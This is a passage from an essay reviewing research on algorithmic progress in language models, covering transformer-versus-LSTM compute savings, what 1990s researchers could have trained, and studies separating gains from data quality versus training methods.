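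Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs of about 1.6 to 20.5 million weights and transformers of about 1.6 to 29 million, and compared how quickly the loss fell as they added compute. The transformer's loss fell faster, so its advantage grew with compute. It needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a high loss, and 29 times less to reach a lower one. They estimate a saving of about 77-fold at the scale of 2017. At the scale of 2023, they extrapolate a 352-fold saving from the change from LSTMs to early transformers alone. Removing several later refinements from the modern transformer barely changed how quickly its loss fell with added compute, so those refinements save about the same proportion of compute at any size.

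For 10¹⁶ operations, the total saving might be only about 20-fold. Zaremba's large LSTM needed roughly 10¹⁶ operations on the Treebank, which would have taken a late-1990s processor at least two and a half years. If methods had improved 22,000-fold at that scale, a researcher in 1998 who knew the methods of 2023 could have reached the same result in about an hour, compared with a month and a half for a 20-fold saving.

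A 20-fold saving is still very valuable. By the estimate used for the MNIST experiments, processors took from the late 1990s to 2010 to become 20 times faster. But with only one processor, the researcher would not have benefited from the transformer's other big advantage, its ability to process all positions in a passage at once.

Training AlexNet on a 200 MHz processor would have taken more than a century. The 44-fold reduction in computation from later methods would have cut that to a little over two years, which is still impractical, and training would also have required a million labeled photographs that nobody had collected. Even with the later methods, researchers in the 1990s would have lacked at least the computing power and the data to train AlexNet.

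A method whose value grows with compute is harder to discover on small machines. Davidson raised this possibility in connection with automated research, and the effect has been measured for the transformer. Anyone who tried the complete modern design in the 1990s should have seen an eightfold saving, but part of that saving depends on refinements made after 2017, so an inventor with only a rough version would have seen a smaller gain.

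Gundlach and colleagues used a simple one-layer LSTM, and concede that better settings might narrow the gap. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale up transformers but have put little effort into scaling LSTMs. Epoch AI also objects that the figures for 2023 extrapolate the measured trend by about five orders of magnitude. This is a serious problem for the 352-fold estimate, but less so for conclusions about the 1990s, because the experiments were on a scale that a patient researcher of that time could almost have reached.

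The measured rate of progress also depends on the starting point. Suppose researchers train the same modern design, a mixture of experts, on more compute every year. This design uses only part of the network for each token and needs half as much compute as an ordinary transformer at any scale. Because this saving is constant, methods show no improvement when measured against ordinary transformers, but they appear to improve by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, which fall further behind as compute grows.

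### Fixed text and plentiful compute

Gundlach's experiments used so much web text that overfitting hardly mattered, and their LSTMs did better without dropout. They provide little evidence about methods for learning more from a small amount of text, which accounted for the progress on the Treebank. Interest in such methods has revived because the amount of text on the web grows by about 3% a year, while the compute used for pre-training grows about fourfold a year.

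In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how good a model can become when trained on 200 million tokens of web text with unlimited computing power.

1. They began with the usual approach, making more passes over the text and enlarging the network. The loss fell for a while and then rose as the models overfit. A network with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million.
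2. They strengthened weight decay, which pulls every weight toward zero during training. The best setting for large networks was about 30 times the usual one. The loss now kept falling as the network grew, from about 3.60 at 300 million weights to 3.47 at 1.4 billion, and the fitted curve levels off at 3.43.
3. They trained several networks of 300 million weights separately and averaged their predictions. Three were already better than the 3.43 predicted for a single network of unlimited size, and with better settings the limit for many networks fell to 3.27.
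4. They combined the two approaches, enlarging the networks and adding more of them. By their estimate, the usual approach would need 5.17 times as much text to match the result.

Both remedies have precedents on the Treebank, where Zaremba's average of ten small LSTMs did nearly as well as one large LSTM with dropout. In March 2005 the English Wikipedia had about 150 million words, or roughly 200 million tokens. If the finding carries over to Wikipedia, that text could have been as useful as about a billion tokens, a size Wikipedia did not reach until around 2008.

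These methods can make up for a shortage of text, but they need more compute than anyone had in the 1990s. Training five networks of 300 million weights with 16 passes each takes about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations. A late-1990s processor would have needed more than 4,000 years. A good graphics card of 2008 would have needed about a year at full speed, and its memory could not have held even one network's weights. Kim and colleagues also found that one network of 300 million weights could learn from the averaged predictions of eight and keep 83% of the improvement. The final model then takes less compute to run, but the eight networks still have to be trained first.

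*Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) treats these methods as one of several answers to the same shortage. Another is repetition. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that training on the same text up to four times is nearly as good as training on new text, but that the benefit fades quickly after that. In their formula, extra passes never do harm. Kim and colleagues disagree because their own models got worse with too many passes, and they point out that Muennighoff's group left out most of the runs that overfit. The 5.17-fold figure also has a weakness, because it compares predicted limits for infinitely large computations.

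### Better text counted as a better method

Ho and colleagues can't tell whether a newer model needed less text because it learned more from each sentence or because the sentences were better. Their estimate attributes both effects to methods. Beren's *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* argues that "algorithmic progress", the usual name for what remains after subtracting compute, is therefore misleading. In Epoch AI's summary, part of the argument is that developers have moved from uncurated web pages to heavily processed and often machine-written text, and spent billions of dollars on data.

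Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, estimated the contributions of data and methods separately. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published method for building and training a model and one public collection of text, and trained small models using combinations of method and text. They scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice, because losses on different texts are not comparable. At 10¹⁹ operations, switching from the 2019 text to the 2025 text improved scores as much as a 12-fold increase in compute, while the newer models and training procedures improved them as much as a 3.7-fold increase.

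Patel and Han report a combined improvement of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. They consider the two gains mostly independent, but independent savings of compute would multiply to about 44-fold. As in Gundlach's experiments, the separate savings overlap, so adding up what each input contributed on its own overstates the total.

Filtering may also matter less for large models, which can tolerate mediocre training text. An experiment this small doesn't measure the benefit of a model design that allows training to run reliably on thousands of machines. Patel and Han think the main contribution of work on models was to make larger amounts of compute usable.

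The 2019 collection contained about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. Most of the later collections are selections from Common Crawl, and the text improved partly through programs trained to pick out the most useful pages. Patel and Han count such a program as progress in data, but the selected pages were often already public, and people had lacked a good way to choose among them.
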